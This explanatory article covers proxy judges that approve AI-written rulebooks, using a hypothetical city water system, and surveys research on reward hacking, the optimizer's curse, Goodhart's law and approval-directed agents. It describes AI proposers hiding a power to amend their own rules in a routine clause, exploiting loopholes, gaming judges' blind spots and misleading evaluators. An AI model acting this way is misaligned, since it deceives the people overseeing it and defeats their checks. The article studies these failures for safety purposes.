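# Gaming a specification approved by a proxy judge

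## What a proxy judge is and what its approval means

A proxy judge is an evaluator whose approval stands in for that of the people it represents. It can be a simulated or predicted person, a model trained on human ratings, or a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) working through a checklist. AI developers already use such judges to score answers during training. Some proposals for directing more advanced systems would give them the more important job of deciding whether the rules or goals an AI will follow are acceptable. How far that decision can be trusted depends on what the judge fails to notice and how likely the AI is to find it.

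A *proposer*, itself an AI, writes a *specification*, which states the goals, rules or criteria an AI is to follow, in ordinary or formal language. It usually adds an argument in favour. The judge considers both and either approves or rejects the specification, or gives it a score that must clear a threshold. If the judge rejects it, the proposer may revise it and try again. Once the specification is approved, an AI, perhaps the proposer itself, acts on it, and the judge has no further role. The *intended standard* is what the designers would want the judge to measure, whether or not anyone can state it. Approval is only evidence that the specification meets that standard.

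Suppose a city wants an AI to manage its water supply. The AI drafts its own operating rules, which cover who gets water first in a drought, how low the pressure may fall, when the AI may cut off a district, and when it must call a human engineer. The city cannot hold a public meeting on every draft, so a simulated panel of forty residents and ten engineers considers each draft, along with the AI's explanation of it, and votes. If the panel approves, the rules take effect.

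No city has done this, but researchers have built the components. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), Yan, Dai and Nie asked simulated residents of Chicago and Houston to vote on 27 combinations of bus fare, sales tax and driver fee. In *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (2024), simulated residents discuss a land-use plan and an AI planner revises it in response, which is a small version of the propose-and-approve loop. Most experimental evidence on gaming, though, concerns smaller things than a rulebook, such as the answer to a maths problem. The structure is the same, but a rulebook is longer and its effects arrive well after the vote, so the results should be applied to rulebooks with some caution.

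### Kinds of judge

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers when given a question, and when given a description of a retired plumber in a dry suburb, it continues with what such a person might say.

That last ability makes simulated people possible. The idea of deferring to a predicted person is older than the models. *A formalization of indirect normativity*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012), gave an early formal version, and in the design called *Abstract approval-direction* an AI picks whichever action its human operator would think best "upon reflection". Present-day simulations are more modest. Researchers put information about a person into the model's prompt and instruct it to answer as that person would. The information may be one line of demographics or the transcript of a two-hour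 interview, as in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024).

A reward model is a network that developers train to act as a judge in reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with a score. The AI produces several answers to a task, each answer gets a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the AI so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three steps in training an AI on a score meant to reflect human opinion: people rate a sample of outputs, often by picking the better of two; the reward model, a second network, learns to predict those ratings; and the AI trains against the predictions. The reward model has to extrapolate from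 the rated sample to all other outputs.

The remaining kind is a language model with a rubric, a list of criteria to check one at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), another language model writes the rubric, with 7 to 20 weighted items for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues turn the judge's verdicts into a score. They add up the weights of the desirable criteria that the answer meets and the undesirable criteria that it avoids, then divide by the sum of all the weights.

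Suppose the water panel used such a rubric. Guaranteeing supply to hospitals has weight 5, stating a repair time for burst mains has weight 3, and letting the AI amend its own rules is an undesirable feature of weight 4. A draft that protects hospitals, omits repair times and does not let the AI amend its rules scores (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75. The same draft with a power to amend the rules should score 5/12, about 0.42. But if that power is in a clause about "routine updating of schedules" and the judge does not recognise it, the draft still scores 0.75.

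### Why use a stand-in at all

Human judges are slow and scarce. In a typical training run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a small model answered 32 maths problems eight times each at each of 300 steps, which required 76,800 verdicts. A person who spent one minute on each would need 32 forty-hour weeks. By contrast, all the judging for a 50-step run in *Autorubric* (2026) cost about $12, and a simulated interview takes a few seconds and costs a few pennies, according to *AI Behavioral Science* (2025).

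Human attention is scarce outside training too. Deliberation among people requires everyone to read, write and come back, even with an AI mediator. To address this, *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public platform where AI representatives write and rank policy statements for absent users.

Another reason to use a proxy judge is that people miss errors even when they have time to check. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which human evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. A faithful stand-in for a person solves the problem of having too much for people to check, but it will miss what the person would have missed. This reason therefore supports only a proxy judge that is better than the people it represents, and someone has to establish that it is better.

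### Misrepresenting the person, and representing a person who is wrong

A proxy judge may therefore approve a bad specification because it mispredicts the person, or because it predicts the person correctly and the person is mistaken. Christiano discussed this distinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. Christiano's weaker claim was that an AI which predicts its operator, instead of asking, will fail catastrophically only if it predicts badly or if the same AI would have failed with the real operator present. Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted this, with caveats, but doubted that the predictions would be good enough. He imagined an important remark that a human would make at least once in a hundred rounds of instructions. In any single round, the best guess is that the human does not make it, so a simulation that follows the best guess each time never makes it, and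 the omission could be catastrophic. A water panel simulated this way would never ask about the backup pumps, even if one of its engineers would eventually have done so.

Simulations can misrepresent people badly when they have little information about them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) put eight policy questions to 640 simulated Koreans and compared the answers with national surveys. The average gap within a demographic group was 29 percentage points. Where the survey showed one group more favourable than another, the simulated groups leaned the same way in 49 of 110 comparisons and the opposite way in 51. Simulated people with the same demographics were also too much alike, so polling forty of them would probably reveal little more than polling one. The original questionnaire asked for a first and a second choice, and two simulated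 people of the same sex, age, education and region agreed on both in 46 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people.

Simulations of people are a good deal more accurate when they have better information. Park and colleagues compared simulations of 1,052 American adults with those adults' own survey answers. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the answers 60.4% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer. Interviews and survey responses together raised agreement to 72.8%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time. So a well-informed simulation can come fairly close to a person on a standard survey. It may not do so on a forty-page draft with a persuasive covering note. *AI Behavioral Science* points out that most studies that establish accuracy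 use a fixed stimulus, a structured setting and a human benchmark.

The real person can also make mistakes, and even a perfect proxy for that person would repeat them. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand trained on human ratings to grasp an object. Because the raters watched a flat image, the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, where it only looked like it was grasping it.

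*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the same effect with text. The model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward built from human preferences. After training, its answers convinced time-pressed evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The evaluators' *false-positive rate*, the share of bad inputs of a given kind that a judge approves, rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task.

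For rubric judges, Mahmoud and colleagues make a similar distinction between cases where the judge credits a criterion that a panel of stronger models rejects and cases where the rubric itself leaves something out. Wrongly credited criteria depend heavily on the quality of the judge. On medical answers, they made up 4.4% of all verdicts for the best judge tested and 37.1% for the worst. Using a strong judge did not fix the rubric's omissions. Even when a model was trained with a strong judge, evaluators who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the model from before training.

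### Misleading the judge, and obeying the letter of the rules

A *blind spot* is a kind of input that the judge approves although it fails the intended standard. Overall accuracy does not reveal blind spots. One judge that Lyu and colleagues audited was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers to maths problems, yet it accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as the correct answer on 63% of problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes blind spots to the way a judge compresses many qualities into one score, which can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

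*Gaming the approval* means exploiting a judge's blind spot to get a bad specification approved. It happens at the time of the vote. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the judge scores an answer instead of a specification. A word problem requires adding 5, 8 and 28. The model sets out every step neatly but gives the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepts the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1. In the water case, the equivalent is the draft that places its power of amendment in a dull clause about schedules and comes with an argument mostly about hospitals.

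A *loophole in the approved text* is a way of obeying an approved specification to the letter while defeating its purpose. It can exist even if nobody misled the panel. Suppose the panel fully understood and approved a rule that water pressure at every monitoring station must stay above a set level. During a drought, the AI could follow that rule by sending water to the streets that have stations and letting the others run dry.

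In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took real regulations whose loopholes had become public and removed the later amendments. They then trained a model to propose strategies that scored well under the old text. The setting was simulated, and another language model scored the outcomes. The model rediscovered strategies matching 61.25% of the amendments that institutions had later made.

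The two can overlap, since a proposer may write a loophole into the draft it gives the judge, but they call for different precautions. A sharper judge can catch a concealed clause, but to catch a loophole it must work out in advance what a capable system might do under the text, which is a much larger task than understanding the text.

### Why no intention to deceive is needed

A model can game a specification or mislead a judge without scheming, though scheming would certainly make matters worse. Liu and colleagues never told their model to look for loopholes, and the arithmetic slip in Wang's example looks like an ordinary mistake. The problem depends on which outputs the process keeps. If the city generates a thousand drafts and adopts the one the panel likes best, a draft whose faults happen to be hard to spot has an advantage over one whose faults are obvious, even if a random process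 wrote both. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection and shifts the model towards whatever won.

*Selection pressure* is how hard a search or training process pushes towards whatever the judge scores highly. *Reward hacking* occurs when that pressure produces a high score on the training measure without the thing the measure was meant to capture. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and reward hacking as training that increases the bias.

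In Wang's experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was trained on school maths problems with another language model as judge. Over 150 steps, the share of its answers to fresh problems that the judge accepted rose from 0.69 to 0.90, while the share that were actually correct went from 0.61 to 0.59. The same recipe with real correctness as the reward raised accuracy by about five percentage points, so the model had room to improve. Neither reward detectably improved the accuracy of an even smaller model, so its flat accuracy is not evidence against the judge.

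### Failure scenarios and repairs

Sooner or later, someone will notice or imagine a *failure scenario*, a case in which the judge approves something it should have rejected. The natural response is a *repair*, which is any change to the judge made in reaction to such a case, such as a new rule, a rewritten rubric or further training. For example, after finding the clause about schedules, the city might instruct its simulated engineers to reject any draft that lets the AI alter its own rules. The panel will then presumably reject the draft with that clause, but this doesn't show whether it would reject a draft in which the AI appoints the committee that alters the rules.

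Checking whether the repair works in general requires a *held-out test*, a set of cases kept out of the repair process and used only for this check. The city could have an outside team write drafts containing other concealed powers, and keep those drafts away from everyone who works on the panel.

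## Why a search for approval finds the judge's mistakes

### Average accuracy and resistance to search

Suppose that 1% of the drafts a proposer might write for the city's water system are flawed, and that the simulated panel approves 5% of flawed drafts and 90% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, 1,000 are flawed, and the panel approves 50 of those along with 89,100 sound ones. If the city adopts one of the approved drafts at random, the chance that it is flawed is 50 in 89,150, or about 0.06%, compared with 1% without the panel.

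Suppose the proposer wants to get a flawed draft approved, perhaps because the flaw gives it more control over the pumps. One draft in 2,000 is both flawed and approved, so even a proposer that writes at random needs only about 2,000 attempts on average. If it can tell which of its drafts are flawed and submits only those, it needs about 20 attempts on average, and 59 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success.

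The panel is the same in both cases, and 90% of its verdicts on random drafts are correct, but that figure is a poor guide to how it will perform against a search. A panel that approved every draft, including the flawed ones, would be right 99% of the time, because only 1% of drafts are flawed. A low false-positive rate on flawed drafts slows a search but doesn't stop it. Cutting that rate from 5% to 0.5% increases the number of attempts needed from 20 to 200.

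These figures are based on the assumption that attempts are independent, but a real judge's mistakes tend to cluster. If all the false approvals come from one kind of clause, a proposer succeeds only by writing that kind of clause, and once it finds one, it can succeed repeatedly. The single brace that passed as a maths answer worked because of a repeatable mistake of this kind.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which a statistical model predicts how well each level of a treatment will work. The predictions are accurate on average, stable and calibrated, and the data come from random assignment. Yet the level with the highest predicted benefit has no real benefit. Such errors arise where data are sparse, and choosing the highest prediction selects a level from that region.

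A proposer can find the judge's mistakes without looking for them. Writing more drafts does not change the 0.06% if the panel only votes yes or no and the city adopts an approved draft at random, but it does if the panel scores the drafts and the city keeps the one with the highest score.

### The optimizer's curse

Write a draft's score as S = V + E, where V is its true value by the intended standard and E is the judge's error. Suppose that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. Their standard deviations, which measure how widely they vary, are σv and σe. The expected value of a draft that scores s is then

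s · σv² / (σv² + σe²).

The fraction is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. So even a judge whose errors average zero across all drafts will, on average, overrate the winning draft. This is the *optimizer's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) traces it to papers by Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006).

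Suppose a search scores 1,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If σe = σv, the scores have a standard deviation of √2 in units of σv, so the winner scores about 4.58, of which half (2.29) is true value and half is error. If σe = 3σv, the standard deviation is √10 and the winner scores about 10.25, of which only a tenth (1.02) is true value. A perfect judge would have found a draft worth 3.24.

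So under these assumptions selection still helps. Even with the noisier judge, the winning draft is on average one standard deviation better than a random one, although about one time in seven it is worse than the average draft. Raising the number of drafts from a thousand to a million lifts the winner's expected value to 1.54 and its score to 15.4. The city will be disappointed if it expects the draft to be as good as its score.

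Auctions have the same problem, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites figures from the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. Most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse. With 16 questions in the set, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

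More questions helped because much of the error came from which questions happened to be in the set. A blind spot is a consistent error, so more votes are unlikely to correct it. If the panel misreads a clause about schedules, it will probably misread it on the second and third votes too, and forty simulated residents who think alike will all make the same mistake.

One can also apply a statistical correction, discounting each winner's advantage by the fraction in the formula. In one of Hu and Tang's checks with 16 questions, this brought the average estimate to within 0.6 points of the held-out result, compared with 5.0 points uncorrected. The correction requires a good estimate of how large the judge's errors are, and it doesn't change which draft wins if every draft is equally hard to judge.

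Some drafts are usually harder to judge than others, and the highest score tends to go to one of those. Suppose 900 drafts follow a familiar format, with σe = σv, and 100 are long and unusual, with σe = 3σv. The best score is about 4.5 among the familiar drafts and about 7.9 among the unusual ones, so an unusual draft nearly always wins. Its expected true value is about 0.8. If the city had thrown out the unusual drafts unread, the winner's expected true value would have been about 2.3. *Decision System Engineering* reports a similar pattern in school rankings. Six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times their share, because a small school's average varies more by chance.

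### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

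Two of their theorems describe a process that accepts only drafts scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. Both assume that value and error are independent. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and value has no upper bound, the expected value of the accepted drafts also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value falls back to that of an average draft. This is because an extreme score then almost always comes from one enormous error, which can occur whether the draft is good or bad.

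If V is still normal but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, the best of 1,000 drafts typically scores around 38, while its expected true value is only about 0.08. With a million drafts, the winning score rises to around 1,200 and the expected true value falls to about 0.003. Beyond some point, more searching makes the winner worse. "Catastrophic" here means that the search achieved nothing, not that it caused a disaster.

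In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When errors are normally distributed, they find only a very weak version of the problem.

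The evidence so far on whether real judges have heavy-tailed errors is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, though one, for random strings, was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found no extreme scores, but they could not search the whole space of more than 10^2000 strings.

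In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails by raising the reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They trained a small model on this reward with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A stronger reward model's rating of the answers first rose and then collapsed. Raising scores to a power while keeping their sign doesn't change their order, so picking the best of n answers would have led to the same choices as with the original reward. Training, however, responds to average reward, which a few huge scores can dominate.

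Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a broad family of heavy tails, the average score of the best of n answers grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n. That family does not include the 1/x² case above. The result limits how much the score can rise, but does not guarantee that true value rises with the score.

Rubric scores between 0 and 1 and yes-or-no votes can't have heavy tails. But many drafts may then tie for the top score, in which case the city again has to ask what fraction of them are flawed.

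### Errors that depend on the quality of the draft

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in which true quality fell as training against small reward models continued. That shouldn't happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, though they don't rule out heavier tails in the earlier models.

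They also show that the favourable theorem can fail even when the judge errs only on middling drafts, those whose value lies between −1 and 1. Suppose its errors there are normally distributed with mean zero, so that it is unbiased at every level of quality. The highest scores still all go to middling drafts whose errors happened to be large and positive, and further selection cannot raise the winner's expected value above 1.

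Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case with a covariance c between value and error. The fraction in the optimizer's curse becomes

(σv² + c) / (σv² + σe² + 2c).

If value varies more than the judge's error does, drafts with higher scores always have higher expected value. With a noisier judge, the reverse can be true. Suppose the standard deviation of the error (σe) is three times that of value (σv), and the correlation between value and error is −0.5. The best-scoring of 1,000 drafts then scores about 8.6σv above average, but its expected value is about 0.6σv below average. A negative correlation like this is plausible because moving money from something useful to something that merely impresses the judge lowers a draft's value and raises the judge's error.

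The city can't tell which situation it is in from the ordinary correlation between score and value. With independent normal errors and σe = 3σv, that correlation is 0.32, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts is worth about 1.02. A second judge might be exactly right about 99% of drafts but have a blind spot for the other 1%, which are worth −5 and which it scores at 10. The correlation is again 0.32. A batch of 1,000 drafts almost certainly contains at least one of these bad drafts, which wins and gives the city −5, even though the second judge looks much better than the first on any ordinary sample. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into a true part and a spurious part, and gives a similar example in which training on a reward that had looked predictive lowers the true acceptance rate.

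### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

The argument so far depends on how errors are distributed. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) asked whether a proxy can differ from the true reward without ever ranking two options incorrectly, which doesn't depend on that distribution. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the 2022 paper's two main theorems and corrects one of them.

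An agent moves between finitely many states and has finitely many actions. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function assigns every policy an expected total reward. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*. They are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the set identically, and a reward function is *trivial* if it gives all of them the same expected total.

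The first theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that for at least one policy, the set also includes every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. Any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable must then be equivalent, so a non-trivial proxy that differs at all from the true ranking must reverse the order of some pair of policies. This is because each reward function has a direction in which a policy improves fastest, and unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one total reward and lowers the other.

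The second theorem shows that, for any finite set of policies and any true reward function, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. For example, if three rulebooks are truly worth 1, 2 and 3, a proxy that scores them 1, 2 and 2 fails to distinguish the second from the third but doesn't rank any pair in the wrong order.

The proof starts with the true reward and gradually changes it into its exact opposite. By the end every strict preference has flipped, so at some point a first preference must become a tie. The reward at that point serves as the proxy, because no preference has reversed yet. A policy's *visit counts* are how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The proof fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, because every preference then becomes a tie at the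 same moment and the proxy is trivial. The corrected theorem excludes that case, which is rare in practice.

For a panel that votes yes or no, "unhackable" means that every draft it approves is at least as good as every draft it rejects. The positive theorem shows that, for a fixed shortlist of rulebooks, an imperfect judge can still be unhackable. The theorem doesn't help anyone build such a judge, because the construction starts from the true reward, and the city needs a panel because it can't write that reward down.

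The negative theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because one reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely a search is to find it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges this limitation and introduces a tolerance ε, so that a reversal counts only if the gap between the two options is more than ε in both rankings.

The paper uses that tolerance mainly for prediction errors, which matter to any judge that must foresee what a rulebook will do. If reward is between 0 and 1 per step and the predicted probabilities for each step are off by at most 0.1 percentage points, no reversal can exceed about 0.09 over an effective horizon of 10 steps, where the total reward is at most 10. Over 100 steps, where the total is at most 100, the limit is about 9, which is ten times larger as a share of the total. Water rules stay in force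 for years, so a panel that predicts next week's pressure very well could still prefer the worse of two rulebooks by a wide margin.

### Effort spent where the judge can see it

Skalse's theorems don't determine which way a proxy's mistakes will push the agent. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) addresses this question by applying a model from economics to an AI and its evaluator. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed with that model that agents in jobs with several tasks move effort away from the ones that are hard to measure.

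The argument starts from five axioms. The quality of the AI's work has N ≥ 2 separate dimensions. The evaluation covers only K < N of them. The AI's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation. The AI's resources are finite. The fifth axiom is that the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools the AI can combine. Only one later result depends on it.

The people in charge give dimension i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it with weight rᵢ. The AI behaves as if its own weight were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on a measured dimension and (1 − λ)wᵢ on an unmeasured one. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the AI's motive that comes from the evaluation, and the rest comes from having absorbed the real goal. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

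The main proposition states that the AI never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the ideal allocation would, and puts in strictly less whenever both allocations give every dimension some effort. Its allocation therefore differs from the ideal one and produces less total value. In the proof, the ratio of the AI's weight to the true weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one, so with a fixed budget the AI shifts effort towards the dimensions the judge measures.

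Suppose the water AI divides one unit of effort between hospital supply, which the panel measures, and pipe maintenance, which it doesn't. Both matter equally, the reward weight on hospital supply equals its true weight, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split is best and gives a total value of 1.41. With λ = 0.5, the AI puts 80% of its effort into hospital supply, and the total is 5% below the best. With λ = 0.9, it puts 99% there, and the total is 23% below. If it optimized only for the evaluation, it would stop maintaining the pipes, and the total would be 29% below.

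Those losses are worth preventing, but they aren't catastrophes, and the model can't represent one. Quality can't fall below zero in it, so the worst the AI can do to a dimension is neglect it. The model also doesn't include clauses that let the AI rewrite its own rules. The losses are measured against the best possible allocation, so an AI that falls 23% short may still run the water system far better than the city did before.

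The claim that reward hacking is inevitable follows from the gap in what the judge measures and the assumption that λ, the AI's concern for the evaluation, is above zero. If λ is zero, there is no distortion, however little the judge measures. The model also holds λ fixed, so the proposition doesn't describe an AI whose concern for the evaluation grows as it becomes more capable or changes when nobody is checking. Wang and Huang discuss an AI that becomes capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself, but only as a conjecture.

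A more serious weakness is how the model counts dimensions. Wang and Huang argue that a judge which gives one overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated it is. But a single score can respond to every quality at once. If it happened to equal the true total, K would still be 1, yet an AI that maximised the score would choose the ideal allocation. The proposition is about qualities that have no effect on the score, regardless of how many scores the judge gives.

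The result about tools needs the same care. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred tools form 4,950. If every tool and every pair adds one quality to check, and evaluators can check five qualities per tool, they cover 50 of 55 qualities with ten tools but only 500 of 5,050 with a hundred. The clauses of a long rulebook can combine in the same way, so there is good reason to expect a judge to miss more in a longer draft. The harm depends on whether the unchecked combinations matter, which we can't learn by counting them.

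### Whether a proxy has to fail

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) made a stronger claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They also imagine a world with limited resources, several valuable features that each have a minimum value, and a proxy that depends on only some of those features. They prove that if optimization settles at a state where the proxy is as high as it can be, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, reducing that feature slightly would free resources for something the proxy counts. This corresponds to an agent with λ = 1. Because the result is about the proxy, they need another condition to conclude that true value eventually falls. They call it *Compactness*, which requires that, for any level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set.

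In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither feature can go below zero, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy leads to a world with no beauty and a true value of about 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where true value is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't guarantee harm. It guarantees only that harm would follow if the minimum for some neglected feature were low enough, which it may not be.

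The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any measure of value with a lower bound. Neth rescales the same total to run from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks worlds. The condition then fails, but maximising happiness alone still leads to a world far from the best one. Whether a proxy does damage shouldn't depend on whether things could get infinitely bad.

He proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best attainable state, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state, which is about as much as Wang and Huang prove. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends below the starting point. A city should worry about the second condition.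 Whether it holds depends on present conditions and on the feature, since ignoring something like the typeface of the rulebook does no harm.

Actual Balance is easy to believe in the water system because streets without a monitoring station have running water today, and no improvement at the stations would make up for losing it. A rulebook that maximised only the pressure at the stations would therefore leave the city worse off than it is now. But the theorem describes only the end result of optimization. Neth points out that it gives no rate, so true value might rise for a long time before it falls, or fall from the start.

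## How an argument can mislead a simulated evaluator

Theorems about proxies treat the judge as a fixed scoring rule, but a simulated person also reads the argument for a draft, and a clever enough argument can persuade them to approve it. This matters most in proposals where only a person's predicted approval defines what the AI should do.

### Approval from someone who never sees the plan

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for specifying what is good by describing how to find out. According to the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, this approach defines an AI's values as something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The designers then don't have to write the values down. Christiano thought his 2012 version was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, but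 he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

His later design requires much less reflection. *Approval directed agents*, an article on Arbital, a website where alignment researchers posted and discussed ideas, describes an agent called Arthur and a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually rate anything, so Arthur can suppose that Hugh has hours, assistants and powerful computers to help him consider a decision that Arthur has to make in a fraction of a second.

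Arthur is limited by what Hugh can recognise. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would think are good. Christiano thought this limit offered some safety. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would act half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values. Christiano thought people would quickly notice the problem unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. But Hugh might approve of such actions by accident, and a search for high ratings could find them.

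Even if Hugh understands everything, the rating scale can lead Arthur to take a bad risk. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, waiting 0.9 and a collapse −100, driving has an expected rating of about −0.01, so Arthur waits. A panel that can only vote yes or no has the same problem, because it cannot express how bad an outcome would be.

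Christiano also worried that if Hugh thought for too long, he might stop caring about the real world or decide that he was in a simulation. Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, which is easier to predict. In a few hours Hugh could read the city's forty-page rulebook, but he probably couldn't work out everything a capable AI could do under it.

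### When the prediction is right and the person is wrong

Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky began with a "genie", an AI that is safe when it consults a human. Christiano proposed turning it into a "pseudo-genie" that usually acts on a prediction of the human's answer and only occasionally asks. His weak claim was that only a bad prediction or a failure of the genie itself could cause a catastrophe. His strong claim was that, if the human behaves sensibly, a bad prediction would cause a catastrophe only if it was obviously and badly wrong.

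He thought prediction errors could be harmful, but expected them to look like ordinary mistakes. An AI doesn't need a subtle theory of human values to predict that its operator won't give an order that predictably gets them killed.

Yudkowsky replied that an error can be obvious to a person and still be a reasonable prediction. He imagined ten barrels that a human can see into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the human will say "red" about the tenth, which contains white ones. The human would consider this a ridiculous mistake, but a good statistician with the same data would make the same prediction. The barrels stand for questions of value that earlier answers don't settle.

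One of his caveats to the weak claim was that replacing the human with a prediction must not create new opportunities to maximise the operator's approval. That condition is hard to meet. Suppose one draft in 100,000 would persuade a particular water engineer to approve something ruinous. If she reads twenty random drafts, the chance that any of them misleads her is about 0.02%. A simulation of her can evaluate a million drafts, and about ten will mislead it. Every prediction may be accurate, since the real engineer would also have approved those ten drafts if she had read them, but she would almost certainly never have seen them.

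The weak claim is therefore reassuring only if the simulated person sees roughly the same drafts as the real one would have. Asking the real engineer occasionally doesn't solve this, because she would probably not see the one draft that mattered, and she would approve it if she did.

In the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky made a similar objection to approval-directed designs. He thought other optimization pressures would find a case where the operator mistakenly approves something extreme. The system would then seek out a proposal that would kill the operator, having correctly predicted that the operator would approve it. He expected Christiano to respond by adding a feature that ruled out this example, and the argument to continue from there.

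Christiano was more optimistic about recognising bad instructions. He thought one could train a classifier to identify most instructions that a human would vigorously object to, provided that it was applied to predictions of what a human would say. He agreed that things might go wrong if something optimized plans to get past the classifier, but he thought this "should never ever happen". A proposer that revises its draft after every rejection is optimizing in this way, even if nobody intended it to.

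### An AI that aims at the verdict

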